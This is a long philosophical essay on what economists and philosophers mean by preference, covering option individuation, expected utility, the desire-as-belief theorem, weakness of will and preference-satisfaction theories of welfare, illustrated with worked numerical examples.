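Mamou objects that this test gives the wrong result for Mauricette, who makes the same three choices for different reasons. She prefers mountaineering to staying at home because she loves skiing, and Rome to mountaineering because she loves the city. But she prefers home to Rome, because being in Italy makes her homesick if she knows she could have stayed at home. For her, Rome needs to be two options, depending on whether she could have stayed at home, while staying at home is the same option whatever she turned down. She would rather go mountaineering than stay at home in either case, so she fails Dreier's test even though her choices make sense. We can't test her consistency until we know which options she divides.

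Mamou also argues that Broome's objection doesn't refute the moderate Humean. Standard decision theory assumes that the description of a problem already includes everything relevant to the agent, but offers no way to check this. So Mamou thinks decision theorists need a separate theory of how people represent their options. That seems a fair response to the charge that no choice could conflict with the theory. The charge is correct if we can choose the description after seeing the choices, but not if independent evidence about the agent's concerns settles the description first. Such evidence is often hard to get, because people can invent a concern when told they have been inconsistent.

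### Explaining a choice by its expected consequences

A theory that could turn out to be false may still offer only trivial explanations. Suppose Marta has promised to bring a cake to a wedding and bakes one instead of buying it. If we explain this only by saying that she preferred baking, we could explain anything she did in the same way. Hausman agrees that explanations in economics would be trivial if they referred only to final preferences, such as Marta's preference for baking over buying. To avoid this, he proposes deriving final preferences from the person's preferences among the possible consequences and their beliefs about how likely each consequence is.

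The standard way to do this is to calculate an action's expected utility. We multiply the utility of each possible consequence by the probability that the person gives it, then add up the results:

Expected utility = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + …

Marta could end up with a good home-made cake, a bakery cake, or a ruined cake and no time to replace it. Suppose her choices in other risky situations with the same possible results show that their utilities for her are 10, 7 and 0. If she thinks she has an 80% chance of baking a good cake, the two actions compare as follows:

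- Baking: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8
- Buying: 7

So she should bake. Suppose she learns that her oven has started to overheat, and she lowers her estimate to 60%. The expected utility of baking falls to 6, so she should buy a cake. She still likes home-made cake best, but her final preference has changed because her beliefs have. With these utilities, she should switch when her chance of success falls below 70%.

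The prediction depends on more than how she ranks the results. Squaring the three utilities gives 100, 49 and 0, which leaves the order the same. But at a 60% chance of success, baking now has an expected utility of 60, which is more than 49, so we would predict that she will bake. The utilities therefore have to come from choices that involve risk, which show how large the gaps between the results are for her.

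Her behaviour could prove the prediction wrong. If she bakes when she thinks her chance of success is only 60%, we have misjudged her utilities or her beliefs, or she doesn't combine them as the formula requires. She might enjoy the challenge of baking in a faulty oven, and adding this enjoyment to the possible consequences could rescue the theory. But without other evidence that she enjoys it, we would be doing what we did for the guest with the die, so Hausman's remedy also depends on a limit on redescription.

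We can still ask why Marta likes home-made cake best, though many economists would say that answering this isn't their job. Hausman thinks they could say more, for example by relating preferences to the properties of the options. But an explanation can be informative even if it leaves its starting point unexplained. We learn something about Marta from the fact that she bought the cake because of the oven, even if we never find out why she wanted to bake.

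The remedy is less helpful with the polite guest. He knows exactly what will happen if he takes the only apple, so uncertainty about the results plays no part in his choice. We could count "having been rude" as a consequence, but it follows automatically from taking the apple, and saying he left the apple because he preferred not to have been rude adds little to saying he thought it rude to take it. His beliefs help explain his choice if they can vary. If he would take the apple after learning there were plenty more in the kitchen, we would know that he cares about depriving the other guests, not about how the tray looks. Hausman's method therefore explains most when people choose an action for its uncertain results, and less when they choose or avoid it because of the kind of act it is.

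### Two guests with the same ranking

Neither remedy answers the charge that the concept can't tell a taste from a norm. Imagine another guest who makes the same choices as the polite one, but for a different reason. She likes apples, but suspects that the only one left is the one that everybody else has picked up and put back. Call her the wary guest. If we could measure appetite and manners separately and add them together, the two guests might look like this:

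| | Polite guest: appetite | Polite guest: manners | Polite guest: total | Wary guest: appetite | Wary guest: manners | Wary guest: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An apple, leaving another | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| A pear, leaving others | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| The only apple | 3 | −2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Their totals are identical. Broome's rule lets us treat the only apple as a separate option for both guests, since it is reasonable to care about rudeness and about hygiene. When we apply the rule, we check whether there is a good reason for the distinction, but we don't record what kind of reason.

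Deriving their final preferences from consequences doesn't distinguish the two guests either. Suppose each can take a pear or commit to taking an apple from a covered dish. They think there is a 60% chance that the dish holds two apples and a 40% chance that it holds one. For both guests, the expected utility of the dish is 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.2, compared with 2 for a pear, so both choose the dish. The theorist had to know about the polite guest's norm to describe his options, but the resulting utilities don't show that a norm was involved.

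We could tell the guests apart by observing them in other situations. If the host says, "Do finish the apples", the polite guest will probably take the last one, while the wary guest still won't. Their total rankings would then differ, provided that we treat "the only apple, after the host has offered it" as a separate option. But we would still need to know something about manners to interpret this difference, because the rankings show only that the host's words changed one guest's choice and not the other's.

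Separating a taste from a norm requires a theory of what the ranking is based on. In *Where do preferences come from?*, Dietrich and List (2010) propose a model in which people's preferences depend on which properties of the options motivate them, and may change when new properties become salient. In such a model, the only apple could be rude to take for one guest and unhygienic for the other. These properties would distinguish the taste from the norm, and Hausman could add them to his account without changing what he means by a preference.

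It isn't clear that we could always find such a structure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several attempts to combine partial evaluations into a total one. Some theorists assign numbers to the options in each respect and add them up using weights, as the table does with equal weights. Others use only the order of the options in each respect, but in 1986 Ian Steedman and Ulrich Krause proved that no rule of this kind can meet four plausible conditions and always produce a complete and transitive total ranking. Still others deny that total preferences come from partial ones. They think people often construct their total preferences when asked for them, and that the partial evaluations are rationalisations they produce afterwards. If they are right, there may be no answer to how much manners contributed to some choices.

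A caterer who supplies fruit for many similar parties can ignore all this, because the total ranking is enough to predict how many apples people will take as long as the circumstances stay the same. But suppose that 100 guests all leave the only apple on their trays, 60 from politeness and 40 from wariness, and the hosts then announce that nobody minds who takes the last one. We should expect about 60 guests to start taking it, but we couldn't have predicted that from their earlier rankings. Anyone who relies on marks that raters made under guidelines has the same problem if the guidelines change.

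The difference also matters to someone who wants to give the guests what they like. The polite guest would be happy to find a single apple in his own kitchen, although he always leaves the last one at parties. To persuade the guests to take the last apple, a host would need to assure the polite guest that nobody else wanted it, but might only need to wash it for the wary guest.

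## Whether a preference is a judgement that one thing is better

The polite guest who leaves the last apple has probably judged that taking a pear would be better. We could say that this judgement is his preference, or that his preference is a separate state which usually follows the judgement but doesn't have to. The difference matters because a judgement can be mistaken in ways that a liking can't, and because people sometimes judge one thing better and choose another.

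### Preferences as judgements

Richard Bradley defends the first view in *Decision Theory with a Human Face* (2017). On his account, to prefer one prospect to another is to judge it more desirable as an object of choice, in the light of all one's relevant reasons. A prospect can be an action, an outcome or any other state of affairs. Johanna Thoma uses the name "judgementalism" for three claims that she finds in the book:

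- Preferences are all-things-considered judgements of relative desirability.
- Preferences are more basic than numerical utilities, which we derive from them.
- Preferences are the only attitudes that directly constrain what it is rational to choose.

Bradley is mainly interested in how a decision looks to the person making it. Someone choosing between two jobs tries to work out which is more worth having, not just which she wants more, and she may get this wrong. Rationality can't require her to take the job that is in fact better, since she may have false beliefs about both. It can only require that her judgements are consistent with each other and that her choice fits them. For an observer explaining someone's behaviour, Bradley allows a looser reading, on which a preference is whatever state plays the causal role of a desire, whether or not the person has consciously judged anything.

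Bradley agrees with Hausman that preferences reflect all of a person's relevant reasons, so their accounts are easily confused. Angner, in *What Preferences Really Are*, took Hausman's evaluations to be judgements that one thing is better than another "all things told". But Hausman now requires only a ranking that influences choice, so Margaret can rank strawberry ice cream above coffee without judging that it is better. A person with such a ranking would usually make the matching judgement too, so the two accounts usually give the same answer. They differ when the judgement is missing, mistaken or ineffective.

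### A boat buyer who adds up badly

Thoma accepts that rationality depends only on attitudes a person can reason from. She denies that preferences, as Bradley understands them, are the only such attitudes.

One of her arguments concerns how people describe a decision before they make it. Suppose a man is deciding whether to take an umbrella and thinks only about its weight. He judges that leaving it at home is better, and leaves it, even though he believes it will rain and hates getting wet. His choice matches his judgement, but he has been irrational because he left out something he himself considers relevant.

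Bradley might say that rain is relevant if including it would change the man's judgement. But to check this, the man would have to make the more detailed comparison, and people simplify their decisions to avoid that work. Thoma concludes that people need a separate attitude about which features matter, and that this attitude constrains their choices too.

Her other argument concerns what an overall judgement is based on. A woman buying a boat cares about price, performance, durability and looks, and she finds mahogany beautiful. Her liking for mahogany is a reason in favour of any particular mahogany boat. It isn't a judgement about the prospect "I own a mahogany boat", which covers every way she might come to own one. She may dread that prospect, since any mahogany boat she could buy would either leak or bankrupt her. When she judges a particular boat all things considered, she adds up her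 attitudes to its features, and the total is not an additional reason.

Suppose a buyer likes almost everything about boat A and almost nothing about boat B, but weighs these likes and dislikes wrongly and judges B better. Thoma thinks she should still buy A, because her mistake doesn't change which boat her reasons favour on balance. She should also buy A if she never makes an overall judgement.

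A judgementalist could reply that decision theory only covers people whose overall judgements are sound, or that it uses a narrower sense of "ought", in which the buyer ought to act on whatever judgement she has made. Thoma answers that the first reply leaves the theory with no guidance for a buyer who has misjudged. The second implies that this buyer ought, in some sense, to buy a boat that she rationally ought not to buy, and it is hard to see what that sense could be. Neither reply provides guidance for a buyer who hasn't judged.

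Thoma's alternative is to say that people prefer what their own reasons support, meaning what they would judge better if they deliberated ideally from those reasons. The three accounts therefore give the buyer different preferences. In every row below, her reasons support A:

| The buyer | Bradley | Thoma | Hausman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misjudges that B is better and buys B | Prefers B | Prefers A | Prefers B |
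| Misjudges that B is better, but her liking for A wins and she buys A | Prefers B | Prefers A | Prefers A |
| Has made no judgement, but is inclined to pick B | No preference yet | Prefers A | Prefers B |

Thoma offers her proposal as an interpretation of theories about how people ought to choose. It works well for that purpose because it identifies the boat the buyer has most reason to want. It would be a poor guide for a boatyard trying to forecast sales, which needs the last column. Thoma's proposal also makes gaps in people's preferences rarer than Bradley's view does, since a preference is missing only when the person's reasons leave the matter open, rather than whenever the person hasn't made up their mind.

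### Acting against one's better judgement

People can also judge correctly and then fail to act on the judgement. Owen has an exam at nine. At midnight he judges that, all things considered, it would be better to go to bed than to watch another episode. He watches the episode anyway, though nobody is forcing him and he hasn't changed his mind.

Philosophers call this weakness of will, or incontinence. Owen acts against his "better judgment", the term that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* uses for a person's judgement about which option is better overall. This judgement need not be wise. Someone who judges it best to rob a bank, but stays at home out of fear, is weak-willed too.

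In an essay of 1970, Donald Davidson defined an incontinent action as one that a person does intentionally while believing that an alternative is open and judging that, all things considered, the alternative would be better. He then pointed out that three plausible claims seem to conflict:

1. If people want to do x more than y and believe they are free to do either, they will do x if they intentionally do either.
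2. If people judge that it would be better to do x than y, they want to do x more than y.
3. Some actions are incontinent.

The second claim implies that Owen wants to sleep more than he wants to watch, and the first implies that he will sleep. So it seems that he can't watch the episode intentionally, and that the third claim must be false.

Davidson kept all three claims by distinguishing two kinds of judgement. As lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare put it, a conditional judgement has the form "relative to these considerations, doing x is best", while an unconditional or "all-out" judgement is just "doing x is best". Owen's better judgement is conditional because it is relative to all the considerations he is aware of. The second claim applies only to all-out judgements, and Owen's all-out judgement favours the episode. He based it on some of the considerations, such as how the last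 episode ended.

These two judgements don't contradict each other, just as "given those clouds, it will probably rain" doesn't contradict "it won't rain". Owen is still irrational, because he had a verdict based on all his reasons but drew his conclusion from only some of them. *Davidson on Actions*, a thesis on Davidson's work, explains that a strong desire causes him to do this without giving him a sufficient reason for it.

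It is hard to believe that every weak-willed person makes such an all-out judgement. Owen might say "this is a stupid thing to do" as he presses play, and he doesn't seem to mean only that it is stupid relative to some set of considerations. Davidson has to interpret the remark that way, because he equates an all-out judgement with the intention a person acts on. He protects the link between judgement and action by choosing which state to call the all-out judgement, much as Hausman protects the link between preference and choice.

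Anyone who thinks that preferences are total evaluations has to decide what Owen prefers. If his preference is his better judgement, he prefers to sleep, so he knowingly chooses against his preference, which choice determination forbids. It is hard to call this a blunder in execution if he does it four nights a week, just as it is hard with the shoppers who reach for the jar at eye level. He may have changed his mind at the last moment, as many people do, but Davidson's definition applies to those who haven't.

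The remaining option is that Owen prefers to watch the episode although he judges that doing so is worse. This fits Hausman's weaker meaning of "evaluation". The exam still affects Owen's ranking, since he would have gone to bed if the series had been slightly duller, but less than he thinks it should. An all-things-considered preference in this sense can differ from an all-things-considered judgement because it reflects how strongly each consideration moved him rather than how much weight he thinks each deserves.

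So if weakness of will ever happens, preferences can't both determine choices and be judgements about what is better. Bradley gives up the claim that they determine choices, so he can say directly that Owen is irrational because he chose something he didn't prefer. In Hausman's terms, Owen's choice matches his preference, and he is irrational because his preference doesn't match his judgement. Both vocabularies can describe what happened, but only Bradley's lets us infer what people think best from their preferences.

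### Reasoning from one preference to another

In *Reasoning with preferences?* (2006), John Broome starts from the requirements of rationality, such as not having contradictory beliefs and believing what obviously follows from what we believe. We often meet these requirements by reasoning. It is less obvious that we can reason with preferences in the same way, and whether we can depends partly on whether preferences are beliefs about what is better.

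Suppose a traveller prefers staying at home to visiting Rome and visiting Rome to mountaineering, but has no preference yet between home and mountaineering. If her preferences are beliefs about which option is better, she can reason that home is better than Rome, Rome is better than mountaineering, and so home is better than mountaineering. Each step is a claim that could be true or false, and the conclusion follows because "better than" is transitive.

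If her preferences aren't beliefs, it is unclear what she would be reasoning from. She could note that she prefers home to Rome and Rome to mountaineering, and conclude that she ought to prefer home to mountaineering. But that conclusion is only a belief about what she ought to prefer. Owen believes that he ought to prefer going to bed, but this belief doesn't give him that preference.

People seem to change their preferences by thinking about which option is better, so preferences and judgements about what is better must be closely connected. But they could be closely connected without being the same, and a theorem in decision theory limits how exactly they can match.

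### The desire-as-belief theorem

In *Desire as belief*, first published in 1988, David Lewis (1999) describes a department that must hire one of two philosophers. Neiss is your old friend, affable and fair-minded. Meane is the opposite, but slightly better at philosophy. You reluctantly vote for Meane because you believe that hiring him would be good, all things considered.

A belief about what is good seems to have moved you against all your desires. Lewis held the view, associated with David Hume, that only desires move people to act, while beliefs show them how to get what they desire. He answered that you also desire to hire the best candidate. This desire is "cold", meaning that you take no pleasure in the prospect of satisfying it, but cold desires can move people too. Similarly, Hausman could say that you preferred Meane all along.

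An opponent might say that this cold desire is really just your belief that hiring Meane would be good. Lewis stated a precise version of the idea, the desire-as-belief thesis. Let A be any proposition, such as "the department hires Meane", and let V(A) be how strongly you desire it, on a scale from 0 to 1. The thesis is that, for a rational person:

V(A) = P(A is good)

If you are 70% confident that hiring Meane would be good, you desire it to degree 0.7.

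Lewis combined the thesis with a second condition, invariance, which states that learning that A is true doesn't change V(A). V(A) measures how desirable you find A, so it can stay the same even though people stop striving for what they already have. Suppose there is a 70% chance that a picnic would be sunny, which you value at 1, and a 30% chance that it would be wet, which you value at 0. The picnic has a value of 0.7. If you learn that it will definitely go ahead, the chance of sun is the same, so its value is still 0.7.

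These two conditions conflict, and the argument takes only a few steps. Suppose you learn that A is true.

1. The thesis should still hold, so your new desire for A equals your new probability that A is good, which is P(A is good, given A).
2. By invariance, your new desire for A equals your old one, which was P(A is good).
3. So P(A is good, given A) = P(A is good).

In other words, A and "A is good" must be independent. Finding out that the department has hired Meane must not change how likely you think it is that hiring him is good.

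This can be true at one moment and false the next. Suppose you have no idea whether the department will hire Meane or whether that would be good, and give each combination the same probability:

| | Hiring him is good | Hiring him is not good |
|---|---|---|
| They hire him | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| They don't hire him | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The probability that hiring him is good is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. Given that they hire him, it is also 0.25 ÷ 0.5 = 0.5, so the two propositions are independent, as the argument requires.

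Now a reliable colleague tells you that at least one of two things is true: the department will hire Meane, or hiring him would be good. This rules out the bottom right cell. The other three were equally likely, so each now has a probability of 1/3:

| | Hiring him is good | Hiring him is not good |
|---|---|---|
| They hire him | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| They don't hire him | 1/3 | 0 |

The probability that hiring him is good has risen to 2/3, so according to the thesis, you should now desire the hire to degree 2/3. But the probability that hiring him is good, given that they hire him, is 1/3 ÷ 2/3, which is still 1/2. If you then learned that they had hired him, you should desire the hire to degree 1/2, which breaks invariance.

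*Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'* (Campbell 2017) gives this step in a general form that does not depend on equal probabilities. Other information can separate the two figures further. If the colleague had told you that the two propositions were not both true, the probability that the hire was good would have been 1/3, but its probability given the hire would have been zero. Except in trivial cases, anyone who updates their beliefs in the standard way can learn something that makes the two conditions conflict. Lewis concluded that the desire-as-belief thesis was false.

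### Replies to the theorem

Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, accept Lewis's mathematics but point out that it treats "A is good" as the same proposition before and after the speaker learns something. On some theories of ethics, "A is good" means "I approve of A" or "A meets my standards", so the proposition it expresses depends on the speaker's state of mind and may change when the speaker learns something. If it does change, the theorem no longer shows a conflict, because it compares the probabilities of two different propositions.

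Lewis had anticipated this reply and thought it too easy. If you can pick a new proposition for each state of mind, you can nearly always find one whose probability matches the desire. Another problem is that if I call something good and you deny it, we would each be reporting our own attitude, not disagreeing. Hájek and Pettit answer that people who assume their minds work alike will treat a difference in attitudes as a sign that one of them has gone wrong, and so will have something to argue about.

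This reply doesn't much help someone who wants preferences to be judgements about what is actually valuable. If calling Meane's appointment good only means that I approve of it, then in judging it good I report an attitude I already have. But Hájek and Pettit also discuss the word "right". On one common view, the right action is the one that leads to the most good, as far as the agent can tell. What is right then depends on the agent's beliefs, although what is good does not. Applying their reply to "right" therefore doesn't turn value into a matter of approval.

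Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, defend the thesis in another way. They describe each possible world by a pair of states, one covering ordinary facts, such as who gets the job, and one covering values, such as how much philosophical ability matters in a colleague. They suppose that a person's beliefs about facts are independent of their beliefs about values. The first table for Meane has this form, since each cell is 0.5 × 0.5. If you learn only ordinary facts, your beliefs about values don't change, and the thesis and invariance can both hold.

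The colleague's remark causes trouble because it mixes a fact with a value. Bradley and List reply that once the two are correlated, we no longer have a reason to accept invariance. They give the example of judging athletic ability by decathlon results. If you are slow over 100 metres but good at the high jump, you may hope that jumping counts for more. If you learned that you would run the sprint well, you might hope that it counts for less.

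Their point seems right in Meane's case. The colleague's remark gave you some reason to think well of the hire. If the department then announces that it has hired him, the remark is true whatever his merits, and it no longer supports thinking that the hire is good. So it makes sense for you to become less confident that the hire is good, and less keen on it. Bradley and Stefánsson (2016), in *Desire, Expectation and Invariance*, go further and argue that invariance conflicts with the decision theory that Lewis assumed. But they find that dropping invariance doesn't save any version of the thesis that allows only two levels of goodness.

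Campbell objects to the tables. He argues that if the thesis is true, the probability that A is good must always equal the probability that something good happens, given A. The proposition "A is good" then already presupposes A, so learning A can't change its probability. Lewis could, as Campbell admits, fall back on his own earlier result, which purports to show that no proposition's probability can always match a conditional probability in this way, but that result is also controversial.

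Even if one of these replies works, the desire-as-belief thesis is a poor account of how much people want things, because it measures confidence that something is good and ignores how good it might be. You may be 99% sure that a cup of tea would be good and only 60% sure that a new treatment would be, and still want the treatment far more. Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, proposed that a rational person desires things in proportion to their *expected* goodness. If the treatment would be worth 1,000 units of goodness if it works, and the tea 1, their expected values are 600 and 0.99. Broome showed that his thesis is consistent with decision theory, and thought that Lewis and his opponents should both accept it. But Nissan-Rozen (2015), in *A triviality result for the "desire by necessity" thesis*, proved that Broome's thesis is compatible with three other reasonable conditions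 only in trivial cases.

The theorem is a weaker objection to judgementalism than it might seem. Bradley, who co-wrote two of these replies, takes a preference to be a judgement that one prospect is more desirable than another, which differs from a degree of confidence that either is good. Owen's case is a more serious objection to identifying preference with judgement, because it doesn't depend on assumptions about probability.

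### What fixes the things considered

An all-things-considered judgement can't be based on literally everything. In *All Things Considered*, Chang (2004) asks what determines which considerations count and how much each counts.

She treats these as separate questions because people can go wrong about either. A professor who thinks only of his own enjoyment when he talks to students has failed to see that their needs matter. One who sees that they matter, but decides that his own enjoyment matters more, has made a different mistake. Physical beauty is irrelevant to hiring a philosopher. A designer choosing between two equally beautiful models can also ignore their beauty, but only because they are equally beautiful, since beauty is relevant to that choice.

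One common view is that considerations determine their own weights, as physical forces do when they act on the same object. Chang doubts this, because the weight of a consideration seems to depend on what the comparison is for. Others think a principle or a purpose determines the weights. But a committee can't tell from "appoint a philosopher" whether originality matters more than historical knowledge. "Appoint the best philosopher" gives more guidance, but only because it refers to philosophical talent, a value that includes both qualities and determines how much each contributes.

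Chang suggests that "all things considered" usually stands for a more comprehensive value of this kind, even if nobody has named it. Two secretaries in 1950 could have judged, rightly or wrongly, whose boss behaved worse, although nobody yet had the concept of sexual harassment. When no such value exists, we can't make the comparison. For example, you wouldn't know how to begin deciding which is best out of a corkscrew judged by its usefulness, a quadratic equation judged by its beauty and a plate of sea urchin sushi judged by its taste. You could invent weights for these qualities, but the resulting ranking would be a stipulation that couldn't be right or wrong.

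Chang admits that she can't explain what makes some considerations belong together, so her proposal may only give the problem a new name. Her distinction between the two questions doesn't depend on that proposal, and it brings out a difference between judgements and total evaluations. The first professor doesn't think his students' needs matter, so his ranking is a total evaluation even though it leaves them out. But his judgement about how best to run the discussion is open to criticism for leaving them out. Chang also denies that an all-things-considered judgement can be a report of which preference is strongest, because we can still ask how much weight each preference ought to have.

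### A better knife and a better essay

A committee that compares candidates by philosophical talent is judging who is the better *philosopher*. This is a goodness-of-a-kind judgement, and the kind determines most of the relevant criteria. A good knife, for example, is sharp, keeps its edge and is comfortable to hold. We can know that one knife is better than another without knowing who owns them or what anyone wants.

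The better knife isn't necessarily better *for me*. If my hands shake, I may be safer with a blunt one. Nor do things necessarily go better, without qualification, when someone has the better knife. If a man is about to attack his neighbour, we should hope he picks up the worst knife in the drawer. Having that knife will be worse for him, given what he is trying to do, but it will still be better, without qualification, that he has it.

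An object can also belong to several kinds. A small, blunt knife may be a bad carving knife and an excellent butter knife, so the question of which of two knives is better may have no answer until we know which kind is meant.

An examiner marking two essays on the death penalty can make all three comparisons. The first essay is tightly argued and defends a conclusion she finds appalling. The second is looser, but funny and short, and she agrees with it. She judges the first to be the better essay. She enjoyed the second more, and it was better for her because it saved her half an hour. She also thinks it would be better if more people read the second, since it might change their minds about executions.

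She gives the first essay the higher mark. In Hausman's sense, she therefore has a final preference for giving it the higher mark, and her reasons may include fairness to the students and her duty to the university. But that preference is between two ways of marking, and it doesn't show that she prefers the first essay to the second as something to read, own or see published. Her judgement that it is the better essay isn't a total evaluation, because it leaves out her enjoyment, her time and her politics, which all matter to her when she chooses what to read in the evening.

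The examiner's judgement takes account of everything relevant to exam essays, and it can be difficult and disputed. A second examiner could agree that they are looking for the better exam essay and still think that originality should count for more. They would then disagree about what makes an exam essay better, and neither could settle this by saying which essay she preferred. If a magazine editor asked them which essay to print, they might both choose the second essay without changing their minds about the marks, because an essay can be a better magazine article and a worse exam answer.

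Like Owen's judgement, a judgement of this kind doesn't guarantee the matching choice. The examiner might know that the first essay is better but give the second the higher mark because it made her laugh. Hausman would have to say that she preferred to give the second essay the higher mark, even though she still thought the first was better.

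## What total preferences show about welfare and public values

The examiner gave the higher mark to the essay she enjoyed less. She put that mark first in her total ranking, but it would be odd to conclude that giving it made her life go better. Economists often draw this kind of conclusion when they advise governments, because many of them measure people's welfare (how well their lives go for them) by how far they get what they prefer.

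This practice rests on the preference-satisfaction theory of welfare, on which being well off consists in getting what you prefer. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, explains that a preference counts as satisfied if the preferred state of affairs occurs, whether or not the person feels satisfied. The theory fits many everyday choices. Someone booking a flight compares prices, departure times and layovers, and regards the flight she prefers as the best one for her. If she is wrong about the length of a layover, she may prefer a worse flight, so most defenders of the theory refer to the preferences people have when they are well informed. But better information wouldn't help with the examiner, who already knew everything relevant about both essays.

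### A father and his four sons

In *Self-interest and the Concept of Self-sacrifice*, Overvold (1980) criticised theories that identify a person's interests with what the person most wants to do, all things considered. He imagined a father who wants more than anything to send his four sons to an expensive college, but whose only real asset is a large life insurance policy. After thinking it over, the father kills himself and makes it look like an accident. His sons all finish college and lead happy lives.

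In *Preferentism and Self-Sacrifice*, Heathwood (2011) describes what would have happened if the father had lived. ("Preferentism" is the preference-satisfaction theory of welfare.) The sons would have had decent but less rewarding lives. The father would have felt guilty from time to time, got over it, and enjoyed many more good years. He knew all this when he chose.

It seems obvious that the father sacrificed himself. An act is a sacrifice only if some alternative would have been better for the person who did it. The father acted voluntarily, so he did what he most wanted, and he was fully informed. If the best life for him is the one he prefers when fully informed, the short life was best for him, and he sacrificed nothing. The same reasoning applies to everyone who gives something up knowingly and willingly, so the theory makes self-sacrifice impossible.

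Hausman's concept of preference makes this problem especially clear, because a total ranking already includes the father's love for his sons and any duty he feels towards them. Sen's point that commitment separates choice from welfare leads to the same problem.

One response is to count only some preferences. Overvold proposed counting, roughly, only desires that involve oneself. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, also think the theory should cover only self-regarding preferences, since the preferences that lead people to give to charity don't seem to contribute to their own welfare. They admit it is hard to say exactly where to draw the line. Heathwood thinks any such line would exclude too much. If what I want most tonight is for my team to win, and it does, the evening has gone well for me in at least that respect, even though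 the match wasn't about me.

Whoever is right about the team, if we accept this response, we can't use the total ranking as a measure of welfare. We would have to know which parts of the father's ranking concern himself, and we can't work that out from the ranking, just as we couldn't tell from the two guests' rankings of fruit which of them was being polite.

### Counting the desires within a life

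Heathwood defends a desire theory of welfare that doesn't restrict which desires count. He argues that Overvold's argument works only against theories that rank a person's possible lives by which one the person prefers. We could instead count the desires the person satisfies and frustrates within each life, giving more weight to stronger ones. The better life is the one with the greater balance of satisfaction over frustration, even if the person prefers another at the moment of choice.

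Suppose the father's desire to send his sons to college has a strength of 40. In the short life he satisfies this desire but frustrates others with a total strength of 10 as he dies, which leaves a balance of 30. In the long life he frustrates the desire to send them to college, but over the years his other satisfactions exceed his other frustrations by 150, which leaves a balance of 110. He can know that the long life is better for him and still prefer the short one.

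Heathwood argues that someone could fully grasp these totals and still prefer the life with the lower one. In the example, an evil genius offers a good Samaritan two options. She can live in luxury, and want to, while everyone else is miserable, or she can toil, and hate it, while everyone else flourishes. Luxury would satisfy far more of her desires within her own life, but she chooses toil because she is benevolent.

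The father's case is easier for Heathwood because the goods he gives up lie years ahead, whereas Alice gives up something on the same evening. She badly wants to go to a disco with her friends but volunteers at a soup kitchen because she thinks it is right. She could leave at any time but doesn't, so throughout the evening she seems to want to be at the soup kitchen more than at the disco. If so, she would seem to satisfy more desire by staying.

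Heathwood thinks this confuses the desires she has at the soup kitchen with those she would have had at the disco. At the soup kitchen, her desire to be there might have a strength of 6 and her desire to be dancing a strength of 5. At the disco, though, she would have acquired new desires, such as to hear the song that was playing, and satisfied desires with a total strength of 9. But if she would have spent the whole time at the disco wishing she were at the soup kitchen, he doubts that she sacrificed anything by volunteering.

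That last judgement is debatable, since a person can find duty joyless and still be unable to enjoy neglecting it. Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant To Well‐being*, argues that distinguishing two senses of wanting helps to settle which desires matter for welfare. In the behavioural sense, we want something if we are disposed, for whatever reason, to try to get it. In the other sense, we are genuinely attracted to it. Alice may want to be at the soup kitchen only in the behavioural sense, which is close to what Hausman means by a preference.

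Heathwood therefore saves the desire theory without treating total preferences as a measure of welfare. To judge what was best for the father, someone who knew his complete ranking of the options on the day he died would still need to know what he would have wanted over the next thirty years.

### Preferences as evidence of welfare

Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, conclude that welfare is not preference satisfaction, but think economists can still use preferences to learn about it. When people are concerned with their own interests and judge reasonably well what will serve them, their preferences reliably indicate what is good for them. On this evidential view, preferences are evidence of welfare in the way that a thermometer reading is evidence of a fever.

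The evidence can fail when one of these conditions isn't met. The father's preference tells us little about his own good because he wasn't pursuing it. In an example from Greaves and Lederman, Ahmed leaves for the station at 6 because he thinks he must to catch the 7 o'clock train. He could have left at 6.30 and would have liked the extra half hour at home, so his preference for leaving at 6 rests on a false belief. A woman who takes a better-paid job may know exactly how long the commute is but misjudge how much she will hate it.

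The evidential view seems to need another condition, at least if preferences are total rankings in Hausman's sense. People's preferences must also follow their judgements about their interests. Owen was thinking of himself, knew the facts and judged correctly that he should go to bed before his exam, but he still preferred to watch another episode.

One advantage of this view is that officials can use data about preferences without first deciding what welfare is. Sarch (2015), in *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, replies that this doesn't fully solve the problem. To know that preferences are good evidence of welfare, we seem to need an independent idea of what welfare is, just as we need an independent idea of temperature to check a thermometer. Hausman answers that we have such an idea, because we know that health, happiness and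 enjoyment generally make people better off, and we can use this knowledge without a finished theory. That seems enough for Ahmed's half hour at home, but not for choices that trade one of these goods for another.

### Informed preferences

Fumagalli thinks economists can keep the stronger claim that satisfying preferences constitutes welfare, provided the preferences are *informed*. He distinguishes these from people's actual preferences, which may rest on mistakes, and from the ideal preferences people would have with complete information and unlimited mental powers. Informed preferences are reasonably consistent and rest on accurate information and considered judgement. How much information is enough can vary with the person and the choice.

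Critics such as the economist Robert Sugden object that this assumes a perfectly rational agent inside each of us, whose preferences our mistakes conceal. Fumagalli replies that economists can work out informed preferences without that assumption. He cites a method developed by Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, in which one option is better for a person than another if she never chooses the second when the first is available. Suppose an employee picks pension plan X over plan Y whichever of the two her employer makes the default. Under this method, X is better for her. If she always accepts the default, the method doesn't rank the plans unless there is evidence that she misunderstood one of them. Researchers can look for such evidence by asking people factual questions about the options or by tracking their eyes to see which options they looked at.

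He also argues that the evidential view applies to only a narrow range of cases. Hausman himself has acknowledged that its conditions "are often not met". When they fail, or when nobody can tell whether they hold, economists need some other basis for judging welfare.

This defence works best against mistakes and inconsistencies. To support it, Fumagalli says that satisfying well-informed preferences *tends* to bring people greater benefits than satisfying ill-informed ones. But if welfare consisted in satisfying informed preferences, this wouldn't be a tendency we could discover. His claim fits the evidential view at least as well as it fits his own.

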